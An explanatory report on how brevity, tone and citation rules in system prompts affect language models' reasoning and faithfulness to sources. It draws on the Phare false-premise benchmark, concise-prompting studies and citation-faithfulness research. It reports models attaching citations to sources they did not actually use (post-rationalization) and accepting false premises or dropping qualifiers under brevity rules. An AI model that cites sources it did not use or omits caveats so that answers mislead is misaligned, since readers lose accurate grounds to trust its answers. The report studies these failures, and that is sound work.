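# How rules on style and citation in system prompts affect AI models' reasoning and faithfulness to sources

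## What system prompts are and what it means to be faithful to a source

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation between a user and an AI language model. It usually covers what the product is for, which topics the model should avoid, and how the answers should look and sound. Some of the instructions are style rules about length, tone or wording, such as "be brief" or "do not hedge" (a hedge is a word that marks uncertainty, like "may" or "probably"). Others are citation rules, which require, limit or forbid naming sources. Both kinds seem to affect only the surface of an answer, and researchers can test whether that is true. To do so, they need to know how the instructions reach the model, what the instructions could plausibly change, and how to define "faithful to a source" so that it can be measured.

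### How the instructions reach the model

A model receives a chat as one long piece of text. OpenAI (2025) describes the order of that text in its guide to Harmony, the format it made for its gpt-oss models. The software first writes a short system message with the date, the available tools and the amount of reasoning the model should do. The "developer message" comes next and holds what most people mean by a system prompt. In the guide's sample, it is the single line "Always respond in riddles". The user's question follows, then a marker that opens the model's turn. Each part is labelled with its role, and when instructions conflict, the model should rank the developer's above the user's.

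When the user asks a second question, the software sends the system prompt again, along with the first question, the first answer, and the new question. The system prompt is therefore part of the input every time the model writes anything. If a user asks for a short answer, the request affects one conversation, but the same request in a system prompt affects every conversation that uses the prompt, including those on subjects its writer never thought about.

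The operator, the company or developer that deploys the model in a product, writes the system prompt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's model Claude should behave, says that operators usually speak to the model through the system prompt and often do not follow the conversation live. Some run automated pipelines with no human user. The document says Claude should assume by default that the user may not be able to see the operator's instructions. It gives the example of an airline whose customer service prompt forbids any discussion of current weather. A customer who asks about the weather will at least learn that the subject is off limits. Users are less likely to notice a style rule, such as one requiring short answers, because a short answer does not look incomplete.

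Model makers are also operators of their own products. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company's website and mobile apps give Claude a system prompt at the start of every conversation, partly to supply facts such as the date and partly to encourage certain behaviour. Updates to that prompt do not apply to developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, contains a rule that calls for "focused, brief, and concise" responses, brief disclaimers and caveats, and a high-level summary when someone wants an explanation, unless they specifically request depth. The same wording appears in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November.

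The programmer Simon Willison noticed the change by comparing the new Fable prompt with the previous one. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), he also reports that the published text is incomplete. When he asked the model about a rule he could not find there, the model's reply described further blocks that depend on which features are switched on, including guidelines for web search and citation. A model's account of its own instructions is not strong evidence, but if this one is right, the published text includes Anthropic's main style rules but not its citation rules.

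### Text as working space

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed number of layers of calculation, then adds the token to the text. If a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to spread the work over several tokens. It can do this because the tokens it has written become input for the next one.

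A model with room to write can work out 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adding them to get 408. By the last step, both partial products are already in the text and only an addition remains. Under a rule to reply with the number alone, the model has to produce 408 directly after the question. Current models can manage a calculation of this size, but there will be harder problems they can't solve this way, and on those, limiting the text also limits the computation they can do. This argument is based on how the models work and does not establish how large the loss is on any real task.

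Reasoning models first write hidden reasoning for themselves, then a visible answer for the user. OpenAI's format puts the reasoning in a channel labelled "analysis" and the answer in one labelled "final". In the guide's example, a model asked about 2 + 2 first notes privately that this is simple arithmetic, then answers. The developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, separately from any rule about the answer.

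Under OpenAI's handling instructions, software should normally discard a model's hidden reasoning after the final answer. If the model pauses midway to call a tool, such as a weather lookup, the software has to return the earlier reasoning along with the tool's result so that the model can continue.

Users are not supposed to see the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* warns that it may contain harmful content and may reveal the rules in the developer's instructions. If those rules can appear in the hidden text, they are present while the model reasons as well as while it answers. A brevity rule meant for the visible answer might also shorten the reasoning, or it might not, and an experimenter who measures only the length of the answer cannot tell which happened.

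### Four ways a rule could change content

A rule may change only the wording, so that the model makes the same claims in fewer words or a cooler tone. There are at least four hypotheses about how a rule could do more, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern of damage to reasoning or faithfulness.

A rule could leave the model less room to work through a problem. If so, errors should rise on problems with several steps but hardly at all on questions that only require recall. The effect should also be smaller when the model has hidden reasoning that the rule does not shorten.

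A rule requiring brevity could leave less room for corrections and caveats. Suppose someone asks why Einstein failed mathematics at school. He didn't, so a good answer has to reject the premise and perhaps explain where the story came from, which takes more words than accepting it. A model may have learned the right fact in training and still leave it out to keep the answer short. If so, accuracy should fall most on questions with false premises or important exceptions, even when they require no working. Anthropic's line about brief disclaimers is a mild rule of this type.

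A rule could also change the kind of answer the model gives. A one-word reply to a contested political question gives a verdict, even if the model would have surveyed the positions in a paragraph. Anthropic seems to have had this in mind, since the Opus 5 prompt lets Claude decline a yes-or-no format on contested issues, give a nuanced answer and explain why a short one would not suit. Tone rules might work the same way, as an instruction to sound authoritative could lead the model to imitate writing that does not express doubt. In such cases, the content would change even when the answer had room to spare, so lifting a word limit would not restore what was lost.

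Citation rules put pressure on a model to produce text that looks sourced. If a model must end every sentence with a reference but has no source for one of them, it can drop the sentence, break the rule or attach a reference anyway. Its choice depends largely on whether the operator allows an alternative. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, instructed a model to cite the supplied document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, required exactly one citation in every sentence but allowed the reply "I don't know" when the passages were insufficient. If an operator demands citations and allows neither alternative, invented or ill-fitting references are likely to be most common where the model has the least to cite.

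One prompt can set off several of these at once. The browsing tool that OpenAI supplies with gpt-oss comes with an instruction to cite pages by line number, followed by one to quote no more than ten words directly. The citation rule makes the answer easier to check, but the quotation limit pushes the model to paraphrase, which can change the source's meaning.

### Two kinds of faithfulness and two ways to count citations

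Researchers use "faithful" in two senses. Source faithfulness means that a statement matches its source, including the source's qualifications. Citation faithfulness means that the model used the cited source to produce the statement, rather than adding the citation afterwards.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define faithfulness to a source by three conditions. The model must have retrieved the cited document, meaning that it fetched and received the document as material for its answer. The document must support the statement, and it must also have causally influenced the statement. A model can meet the first two conditions and fail the third by answering from what it learned in training and then looking for a document that matches. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

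For counting, the standard measures come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Nearly every statement about the outside world goes into the count, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement:

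precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P covers citations that support only part of their statement. These count only if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does. For example, if a sentence claims that cycling helps the heart and lowers cholesterol, and one cited page supports the first claim while another supports the second, both citations count.

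Low recall means that statements lack supporting citations, while low precision means that many citations are irrelevant. An answer that cited every supporting source along with a great many irrelevant ones would have high recall but very low precision.

Suppose a source has two sentences: "Coffee contains caffeine. In a trial of 40 adults, a cup after dinner delayed sleep by about 20 minutes, but only in people who rarely drank coffee." A model uses this source to write an answer with three statements and two citations.

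| Statement in the answer | Citation | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee contains caffeine. | yes | fully |
| A cup after dinner delays sleep by about 20 minutes. | yes | partly: the limit to rare drinkers is gone |
| Decaffeinated coffee avoids the problem. | none | no |

Only the caffeine statement has full support from its citation, so citation recall is 1/3, or 33%. Precision is 1/2, or 50%, because the sleep citation supports only part of its statement and no other citation supports the rest. Liu and colleagues also combine recall and precision in a harmonic mean, which is 0.4 here. For source faithfulness, one of the two statements that cite the source reports it correctly.

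These figures depend on the grader's judgement. A lenient grader might accept the sleep statement despite its missing qualifier, since the source does mention the 20 minutes. Recall would then rise to 67% and precision to 100%. The figures can also depend on the scoring rule. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) gives credit to any citation that fully or partly supports its statement, provided the statement as a whole has full support. This rule gives the same result as Liu and colleagues' rule on the coffee answer. The two rules differ when one citation supports a whole statement and another supports only part of it, because Liu and colleagues give the partial citation no credit.

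The table omits citation faithfulness because it can't be judged from the answer alone. Testing it requires changing the source and checking how the answer changes. Suppose a researcher deletes the sentence about caffeine and runs the model again, and it still writes that coffee contains caffeine, with the same citation. The model evidently got that fact from training. If the researcher then changes 20 minutes to 35 and the answer changes to 35, the sleep statement came from the source. By the three conditions, neither citation is faithful, because the model overstated what the source said about sleep and got the caffeine fact right without using the source.

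So a citation can be correct even if the model didn't use the source. A reader who looks up the caffeine claim will find it confirmed, but the citation gives no assurance that the answer would have been different if the source had disagreed. Van Dort and Heuss give a more serious example, in which a medical system recalls a drug interaction from training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. This doesn't seem to be rare. When Khan and Bhuyan inserted four words of a small model's answer into another passage, about one in seven citations moved to that passage on questions based on Wikipedia.

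A low recall score can come from a bad answer or from bad citing. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, illustrate this with a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If a model answers "1960", the answer is wrong and better citations would not help. A model that gives the right date but cites only the report of the coup has cited too little, and the reader has to find out separately that Kinshasa is the capital. A style or citation rule could cause either failure, and each would need a different remedy.

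### Omission and distortion

When a model shortens a source, it always removes something, so a lost detail is not automatically a fault. Omission is dropping a true claim or a qualifier, and distortion is changing the meaning of what remains. A cut has distorted the source if the source could be true while the remaining sentence is false.

In the coffee example, leaving out the sentence on caffeine or the number of participants is an omission. The second is more serious because the reader can no longer see how small the trial was. Leaving out "only in people who rarely drank coffee" is a distortion, because the sentence then also covers people who drink coffee every day, for whom the trial found no delay. Each cut is only a few words, so a word count would not show the difference.

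The test checks single sentences, so it misses answers that mislead as a whole. If a source reports that a drug relieves pain and damages the liver, an answer that mentions only the pain relief contains no false sentence. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith count this as a form of deception when the model does it to mislead, and they list technically true statements and selective emphasis among the ways to create a false impression. An answer that is short because of a brevity rule may not be meant to mislead, but it gives the reader the same wrong idea about the drug.

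Citation measures can barely detect omissions because they score only the statements in the answer. If the model had written only "Coffee contains caffeine", with its citation, it would have scored 100% on both recall and precision without telling the reader anything about sleep.

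## The Phare test of instructions to answer briefly

Omissions are usually hard to score because somebody has to decide what the answer should have included. Questions with false premises are easier to score, since the researcher knows beforehand that a good answer must not accept the premise. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) used such questions in *Phare* to test the effect of system prompts that ask for short answers. Phare is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with scoring rules, from Giskard, a French company that sells testing of AI systems. The brevity test is a small part of it, alongside tests for stereotypes, harmful advice and mistakes in using software tools.

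### How the test worked

The team collected articles from satirical websites such as The Onion, Le Gorafi and El Mundo Today, along with ironic or misleading forum posts. The models had probably read some of this material in training, where a joke can look much like a news report. A language model turned the articles into questions, and people removed the unclear questions. The public set contains 876 prompts based on satire: 401 in French, 318 in English and 157 in Spanish.

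Each prompt paired a question with either neutral instructions or instructions to answer concisely. One of the four neutral versions had no system prompt, and the other three said little more than that the model should answer the user's questions. The four concise versions added a request to answer "in a concise manner", "in a few words", "briefly" or "in a short manner". Using several wordings makes it less likely that one odd phrase caused the result. Each model received about 446 prompts asking for concise answers and 430 neutral ones.

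The 17 models came from eight companies, and none was a reasoning model. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged every answer by majority vote. The judges saw the satirical answer and a note explaining why it was satire.

When a question assumed something made up, the judges passed the model if it didn't go along with the story, and merely saying that it wasn't aware of any such event was enough. When a sensible question had an absurd satirical answer, they passed the model as long as it didn't repeat the joke as fact. For example, the satirical answer to a question about the second most common cause of death in the United States is yoga, so a model that answered "shark attacks" would have passed. The score therefore measures resistance to particular false stories, and a model can do well on it while getting facts wrong.

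### Eleven of the 17 models did worse

Under the concise instructions, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse, including all three Claude models, both Mistral models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2. Le Jeune and colleagues applied a standard correction for multiple tests, because 17 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive on average even if brevity had no effect. The six models with no significant change included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 Max. Brevity may still affect these six, because a model that already accepts many false stories under neutral instructions has less room to get worse.

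The paper reports drops of "up to 20%". The company's announcement, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), also reports a 20% drop and includes a chart of individual models' scores. Using that chart, PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way* lists Gemini 1.5 Pro's score as 84% with neutral instructions and 64% with concise ones. The reported 20% is therefore a drop of 20 percentage points, or about 24% of the original score. The share of answers that failed more than doubled, from 16% to 36%.

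Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so they may have marked the short ones down. Le Jeune and colleagues checked for this by reviewing 50 judgements with instructions to be concise and 50 without, and found three errors in each group. Samples of 50 are too small to exclude a difference of a few points, but a bias large enough to produce a 20-point drop would probably have shown up. The judges were also among the models tested, so each helped to grade its own answers. This is a bigger problem for ranking the models than for comparing one model's results under two sets of instructions.

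Another part of Phare makes it less likely that brevity simply strengthens a model's tendency to agree with users. Users stated false claims either tentatively or with great confidence, and 10 of the 17 models rejected significantly fewer claims when the user sounded sure. These were often not the models that brevity affected. Qwen 2.5 Max and GPT-4o mini were significantly affected by the user's confidence but not by brevity, while the reverse was true of the three Claude models.

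Giskard has a commercial interest in results like these, and Dora's post ends with an invitation to book a demo. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public bank Bpifrance supported the project, but the 20-point drop was in a Google model, which is some reassurance about the funding. Outsiders can also check the work, because the evaluation code and some of the test samples are public. Giskard's *Methodology* lists about 2,800 public samples for hallucination and about 6,000 private ones.

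The drop also doesn't measure how many more errors a product would make. According to *Don't \`Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), most questions people really ask have true premises, and many benchmarks contain far too many questions with false premises. If one question in 50 had a false premise, and a brevity rule caused 20 more failures per 100 such questions, the product's overall failure rate would rise by 0.4 percentage points. The harm would fall mostly on users who were already misinformed.

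### Did the models run out of room?

Like the question about Einstein and mathematics, the paper's sample question has a false premise. The question is which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, won an election. No such plan exists, but the wording implies that one does and calls for only the name of a country as an answer.

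| Possible answer | Words | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy. | 1 | no |
| No country has announced such a plan. | 7 | yes |
| No country has announced such a plan; the story that Italy would send its Carabinieri seems to come from a satirical website. | 22 | yes |

Dora attributes the drop to the extra words needed to correct an error. On this account, a model told to be brief must choose between a short made-up answer and a refusal that looks unhelpful. The post first says that this "seems" to be the reason, then states in its conclusion that models "simply don't have the space" to correct the error. The paper says only that the result suggests a similar explanation.

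Neither of them measured it, and the sample question gives some reason for doubt. The judges would have accepted the seven-word answer, which is brief by any normal standard. Of the four concise instructions, only "in a few words" makes an answer of that length much harder to give. If the model had enough space to pass, lack of space can't be the whole explanation. It seems at least as likely that the instruction led the model toward a different kind of answer. A question beginning "which country" already calls for a name, and a request for brevity makes a bare name seem even more appropriate. The false answer printed in the paper is long, with a secret Franco-Italian agreement and a reference to *Le Monde*, so the models could also give false answers when they wrote at length.

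Giskard could have tested the explanation with material it already had. If space were the problem, "in a few words" should do more harm than "in a concise manner", but the paper pools the results for all four wordings. Brevity should also do less harm on ordinary factual questions. Phare has 679 of these, drawn from news and Wikipedia, but the paper reports the effect of brevity only for the satirical prompts. Other studies, including *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), have found that brevity can leave accuracy on benchmark questions unchanged or even raise it. This fits the idea that false premises are a special case, although those studies used different models and prompts.

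### Reasoning models and newer tests

The models in the first Phare test date from 2024 and early 2025, and companies have since replaced nearly all of them. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) describes the second version, which Giskard released in December 2025. It added reasoning models and covered newer systems such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The reasoning models were better than the others at debunking false claims that the user stated explicitly, but they had no statistical advantage on leading questions or subtle false premises.

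If models accepted false premises because brief answers left them no room to think, hidden reasoning should have helped. But reasoning models also differ from the others in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hidden reasoning.

Berenstein reports no result for the concise instructions, but does report that GPT-5 and other new flagship models showed little or no improvement in hallucination resistance over their predecessors from 18 months earlier. The first test may therefore be less outdated than its list of models suggests, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of its concise system prompts on 2026 models.

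The study closest to the Phare test is *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models on 300 false premises between January and March 2026. One prompt was a request for the key features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, though the car reached customers in 2012. The researchers sent each request alone and then with one addition at a time, such as a general request for brevity or a length limit. They put the additions in the user's message, not in a system prompt. The table shows the share of false premises that each model accepted without hedging.

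| Model | Request alone | With a brevity request | With a length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 2.3% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.0% | 6.0% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3% | 11.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A general request for brevity, the closest match to most of Phare's wordings, added 2.2 points on average, and most of that came from DeepSeek. A length limit added 8.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result hardly changed in either case, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown one of the clearest drops in Phare. The newer model may be more robust, or these premises may be easier to spot. On their own, the premises very rarely fooled the models, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro failed 16% of Phare's questions even under neutral instructions.

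Part of the increase comes from answers that no longer hedge. Chen and colleagues also counted answers that accepted the premise but expressed some uncertainty, and for Gemini these fell from 8.7% to 3.0% under a length limit. Counting both kinds, Gemini's acceptance of false premises rose from 10.0% to 20.7%, an increase about a third smaller than the one in the table. With Grok, the general brevity request lowered total acceptance from 9.0% to 6.7%, while acceptance without a hedge rose by one percentage point.

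Chen and colleagues also varied the word limit from 50 to 3,000, in prompts that discouraged the model from adding anything beyond the task. Gemini accepted 39.5% of the premises at 3,000 words, compared with 29.3% at 50 words and 14.7% with no limit. DeepSeek also did worse at 3,000 words than at 50. A 3,000-word answer has plenty of space for a correction, so lack of space cannot be the main cause for these two models. Perhaps any stated length makes the request look like an order for a finished document, which the model then writes.

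But the rates for the other two models, GPT-5.1 and Grok, fell as the word limit grew. GPT-5.1 accepted 18.3% at 50 words and 11.7% at 3,000, almost the same as its 11.3% with no limit. Chen and colleagues say that the sharp drop comes only when the limit is removed entirely, but their figures show this clearly only for Gemini. Lack of space may partly explain the results for GPT-5.1 and Grok.

An operator might try to repair the damage by adding to the system prompt an explicit instruction to check facts. Chen and colleagues tested this on two small models, using 134 requests that each combined a false premise with several task instructions. They chose these requests because one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, had accepted every false premise. With the added instruction, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 20.5% of the premises. LLaMA3.1-8B corrected 39.6% without the instruction and 38.1% with it.

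## Short working and accuracy on benchmark questions

Most benchmark questions have one right answer, such as a number or a letter, and contain no false story for the model to reject, so a brevity rule should do harm only when the model needs space to work out the answer. It might even help, because a model that writes at length has more chances to make a mistake. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* makes the strongest claim of this kind, that large models gained 26 percentage points when told to be brief.

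### A large gain on 115 questions

In the paper, MD Azizul Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 questions from five standard benchmarks. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA and MMLU-STEM are multiple-choice tests of school science, everyday knowledge, and more advanced science and maths. The models had between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training and a rough measure of its size. The large models did clearly better than the small ones on 715 questions, as expected, but the small models did better on 115 questions, by an average of 28 points.

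Hakim's explanation is that large models overthink, elaborating more than the question needs and accumulating errors as they go. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 questions to three small and four large models with three sets of prompts.

| Condition | Maths | Reading comprehension | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | the problem, then "Solution:" | only "Yes" or "No" | the question, then "Answer:" |
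| Brief | essential steps in under 50 words | yes or no, and why, in ten words or less | the letter and one sentence of explanation |
| Answer only | the final number | yes or no | the letter |

The models answered this share of the 115 questions correctly:

| Models | Control | Brief | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four large models | 40.2% | 66.5% | 61.7% |
| Three small models | 84.4% | 81.3% | 69.5% |

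The brief prompts cut the large models' median response from 197 tokens to 78. Accuracy was lower when prompts asked for no working than when they asked for brief working, by about five points for the large models and twelve for the small ones. These gaps probably understate the value of working, because the large models' "answer only" responses still had a median length of 57 tokens. A letter or a number takes only a few, so the models must often have written more than the prompt allowed.

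The reversal in the paper's title happened on two of the benchmarks. Under the brief prompts, large models scored 8 points higher than small ones on GSM8K and 16 points higher on MMLU-STEM. However, only 13 of the 115 questions came from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU-STEM.

BoolQ was the exception, with the small models' lead growing slightly from 23.5 points to 24.3. Hakim suggests that reading comprehension requires a model to connect different parts of a passage, so cutting the elaboration causes errors, but a difference between the prompts may be a simpler explanation. The control prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the "brief" prompt also asked for a reason. The brief prompt therefore asked for more text than the control did, so the BoolQ result isn't evidence about the effect of brevity.

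### Why the choice of questions matters

The 26-point gain comes entirely from questions on which large models had already done badly. Hakim did not test the brief prompts on the other 1,370 questions. This is a serious problem, because almost any change of prompt could show a gain on questions chosen this way.

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions with two equally good prompts. It gets 800 right each time, but not the same 800, because the change in wording makes some borderline answers right and an equal number wrong.

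| Questions | Right with prompt A | Right with prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 that the model failed with A | 0 (0%) | 60 (30%) |
| The 800 that it passed with A | 800 (100%) | 740 (92.5%) |
| All 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

A researcher who tests B only on the 200 questions that A got wrong will see accuracy on them rise by 30 points, even though B is no better than A overall, because the 60 questions on which B does worse are among the 800 that the researcher did not retest.

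Hakim's control condition couldn't correct for this. It reused the prompts used to select the questions, and the models always chose the most likely next token, so a rerun would mostly repeat the earlier failures, and only the new prompts could change them. The large models scored 40.2% in the control condition, close to the 41.5% that large models had originally scored on these questions.

The selection also had the opposite effect on the small models. They had done well on these questions, so a change of prompt should make them slightly worse, and it did. The paper treats the contrast between large and small models as proof that verbosity caused the errors, but selection alone would produce the same contrast. Selection would also explain why the answer-only prompts, which removed the working that supposedly helps, still beat the control by more than 21 points.

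Brevity may still have helped. A fourth condition, with reworded prompts that didn't ask for brevity, would have shown how much of the gain any change to the prompts could produce. Without one, readers can only work out what the result would mean for the full set. If brief prompts had no effect on the other 1,370 questions, the overall gain would be about two points (115 × 26.3 ÷ 1,485). A loss of 2.2 points on those other questions would cancel that gain. Hakim calls the narrowing of the gap an upper bound, but for a different reason: the four large models had shown a stronger tendency to overthink than large models in general.

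Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tested brevity on questions that they had not selected because models failed on them. They gave five models 500 questions each from GSM8K, the maths part of MMLU-Pro, and MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. Replacing "Think step-by-step" with "Be concise" shortened the responses by 13% to 32%. Accuracy changed by less than three percentage points in 13 of the 15 comparisons. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, one of Hakim's four large models, fell from 96.2% to 95.8%.

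The same model is also the best evidence in Hakim's favour. On MATH-500 its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 67.0% with "Be concise", and several other prompts that shortened its working also beat the step-by-step one. Long working may have hurt this model on hard problems, but such an effect would be unusual, since none of the other four models gained even two points on the same set.

### Newer models on the full benchmarks

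Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, used the same five benchmarks as Hakim, with 11,465 questions and eight mostly newer models. The title alludes to the "caveman" style that people promote as a way to save tokens. The researchers put the rule in the system prompt and varied its strictness over five levels:

- full sentences, with step-by-step reasoning
- telegraphic, with no articles, conjunctions or prepositions
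- keywords, with only nouns and main verbs
- noun phrases, with no verbs at all
- a budget of 15 tokens for the entire response

The three middle levels allowed numbers and mathematical symbols, and the model could still show its steps. The table gives the accuracy of the four commercial models on two of the benchmarks.

| Model | GSM8K: full sentences | GSM8K: telegraphic | GSM8K: 15 tokens | BoolQ: full sentences | BoolQ: telegraphic | BoolQ: 15 tokens |
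|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 95.6% | 57.5% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 69.2% | 90.1% | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.1% | 95.9% | 12.7% | 85.7% | 86.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 38.5% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 90.9% |

Dropping function words barely reduced these models' accuracy. The 15-token budget greatly reduced their accuracy on arithmetic but slightly improved it on reading comprehension, the opposite of what Hakim's explanation for BoolQ would predict. These results fit the idea that a model loses accuracy when it has no room for steps that depend on one another, and that most yes-or-no questions about a short passage don't need such steps. Weaker models lost more accuracy at the telegraphic level. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, fell from 82.4% to 72.3% on GSM8K.

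Telegraphic answers also made GPT-4o and the two Claude models between 1.4 and 2.4 times cheaper per question on average, although Adeyemi and colleagues point out that part of the saving arises because many of the questions need only a letter or a "yes". Removing the little words from the user's question instead usually lowered accuracy, and it raised the cost by 3% to 15% on three of the four commercial models because they gave longer replies.

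Some of the apparent gains in accuracy arose because telegraphic responses were easier to mark. A program searched each response for the final answer and marked the response wrong if it found none. On MMLU-STEM, telegraphic answers seemed to raise the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B, another small open model, from 36.5% to 71.9%. But the program found an answer in only 49% of the full-length responses, compared with 88% of the telegraphic ones. Among responses where it found an answer, accuracy rose from about 74% to about 82%. Full-length responses had a limit of 400 tokens, so some may have stopped before the final line. Adeyemi and colleagues report a gain as real only if the program found an answer in at least 95% of the full-length responses.

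A second reason to doubt the 26 points is that Hakim counted unreadable answers as wrong. The multiple-choice control prompts didn't specify a format, whereas the brief ones asked for the letter. The gap between small and large models narrowed most on a multiple-choice test, ARC-Easy, from 71 points to 19. Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. This suggests the program was reliable across the study as a whole, but its error rate could still be higher on the 115 questions that large models seemed to fail.

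### Correct answers that fail a matching test

Accuracy depends only on the final answer, so Adeyemi and colleagues checked the rest of the text by comparing each terse response with the same model's full-length response to the same question. A small language model trained to judge implication counted the two as a match only if each implied the other. At the telegraphic level, 51.9% of the responses from six non-reasoning models were correct but didn't match the full-length response.

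A short response can fail this test just by leaving information out. One BoolQ question asks whether Harry Potter and the Escape from Gringotts is a roller coaster ride. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's full response cited the passage's description of an indoor steel roller coaster at Universal Studios Florida and concluded that the answer was yes. Its telegraphic response was "Yes." The short response is true and consistent with the long one, but the pair fails because the ride's being indoors, made of steel or in Florida can't be inferred from "Yes."

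Under a looser check, which required only that the text support the right answer, the share of correct but failing responses was 11.4%. Most of the 51.9% therefore seems to reflect missing detail rather than a changed answer or a contradiction. The researchers describe the result as a difference in surface text and don't claim that the meaning changed. They didn't measure how often two ordinary full-length responses to the same question fail to match, so it's unknown how much of the 51.9% would occur without a brevity rule.

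Adeyemi and colleagues argue that length can't explain the mismatch. When they cut each full response to the length of the terse one and compared the two again, the mismatch rate rose to 80.4%. But the cut removes the end of the full response, where the conclusion usually is. In the roller coaster example, the shortened text would be little more than "To determine", and no sensible answer could match that. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, the rate rose from 18% to 92%, which looks much more like an effect of cutting the full responses than a hidden fault in the terse answers.

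The missing text still matters, because a user who disagrees with "Yes" has no evidence to check, and a company that stores the responses as an audit trail has no record of why the model gave each answer.

### How much working a problem needs

The telegraphic rule left arithmetic intact and the 15-token budget wrecked it, which suggests that a problem needs a certain amount of working and that the rest is optional. Lee and colleagues call this minimum the problem's token complexity. Their hypothesis is that, for a given model and problem,

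the answer is right if t ≥ τ, and wrong if t < τ

where t is the number of tokens in the response and τ (tau) is the minimum. It shouldn't matter how the model spends the tokens, as long as the text is reasonably informative.

To estimate τ for each question, the researchers used 31 prompts that shortened the working. Some limited the number of words or steps, while others asked for equations only, for Chinese, or for text without spaces. On one MATH-500 question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when its response was longer than about 53 tokens and wrong when it was shorter, with two exceptions among the 31 prompts. Across all models and benchmarks, the best threshold for each question correctly classified 90% to 97% of responses as right or wrong. These figures somewhat overstate the support for the hypothesis, because the researchers fitted each threshold to the same responses that it then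 classified. A low threshold also fits any question that a model nearly always gets right, whether or not length matters.

The estimated minimums were far below what the models normally write. GPT-4o needed an average of 24 tokens on GSM8K but wrote 190 even when told to be concise. On MATH-500 it needed 172 and wrote 505. Most of a typical response is therefore unnecessary for reaching the final answer, but the minimum varies widely between problems. If three problems need 20, 60 and 200 tokens, a limit of 100 is above their average of 93 but still makes the third unsolvable.

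A general style rule lets a model write more on hard problems, and models do so to some extent. When the prompt told GPT-4o to forget about proper grammar, the length of its responses had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the estimated minimums (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). With a ten-word limit, the correlation was 0.28.

But the threshold can't be the whole explanation. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, used a system prompt that told models to think step by step, with at most five words per step but no limit on the number of steps. Asked how many lollipops Jason gave away if he had 20 and has 12 left, a model should write something like "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". The researchers tested this on GSM8K with and without worked examples of the style in the prompt.

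| Model | Worked examples | Full working | Five-word steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 95.4% (205 tokens) | 91.1% (44 tokens) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 95.8% (190 tokens) | 91.4% (40 tokens) |
| GPT-4o | no | 94.8% (278 tokens) | 84.4% (76 tokens) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 90.4% (249 tokens) | 65.5% (74 tokens) |

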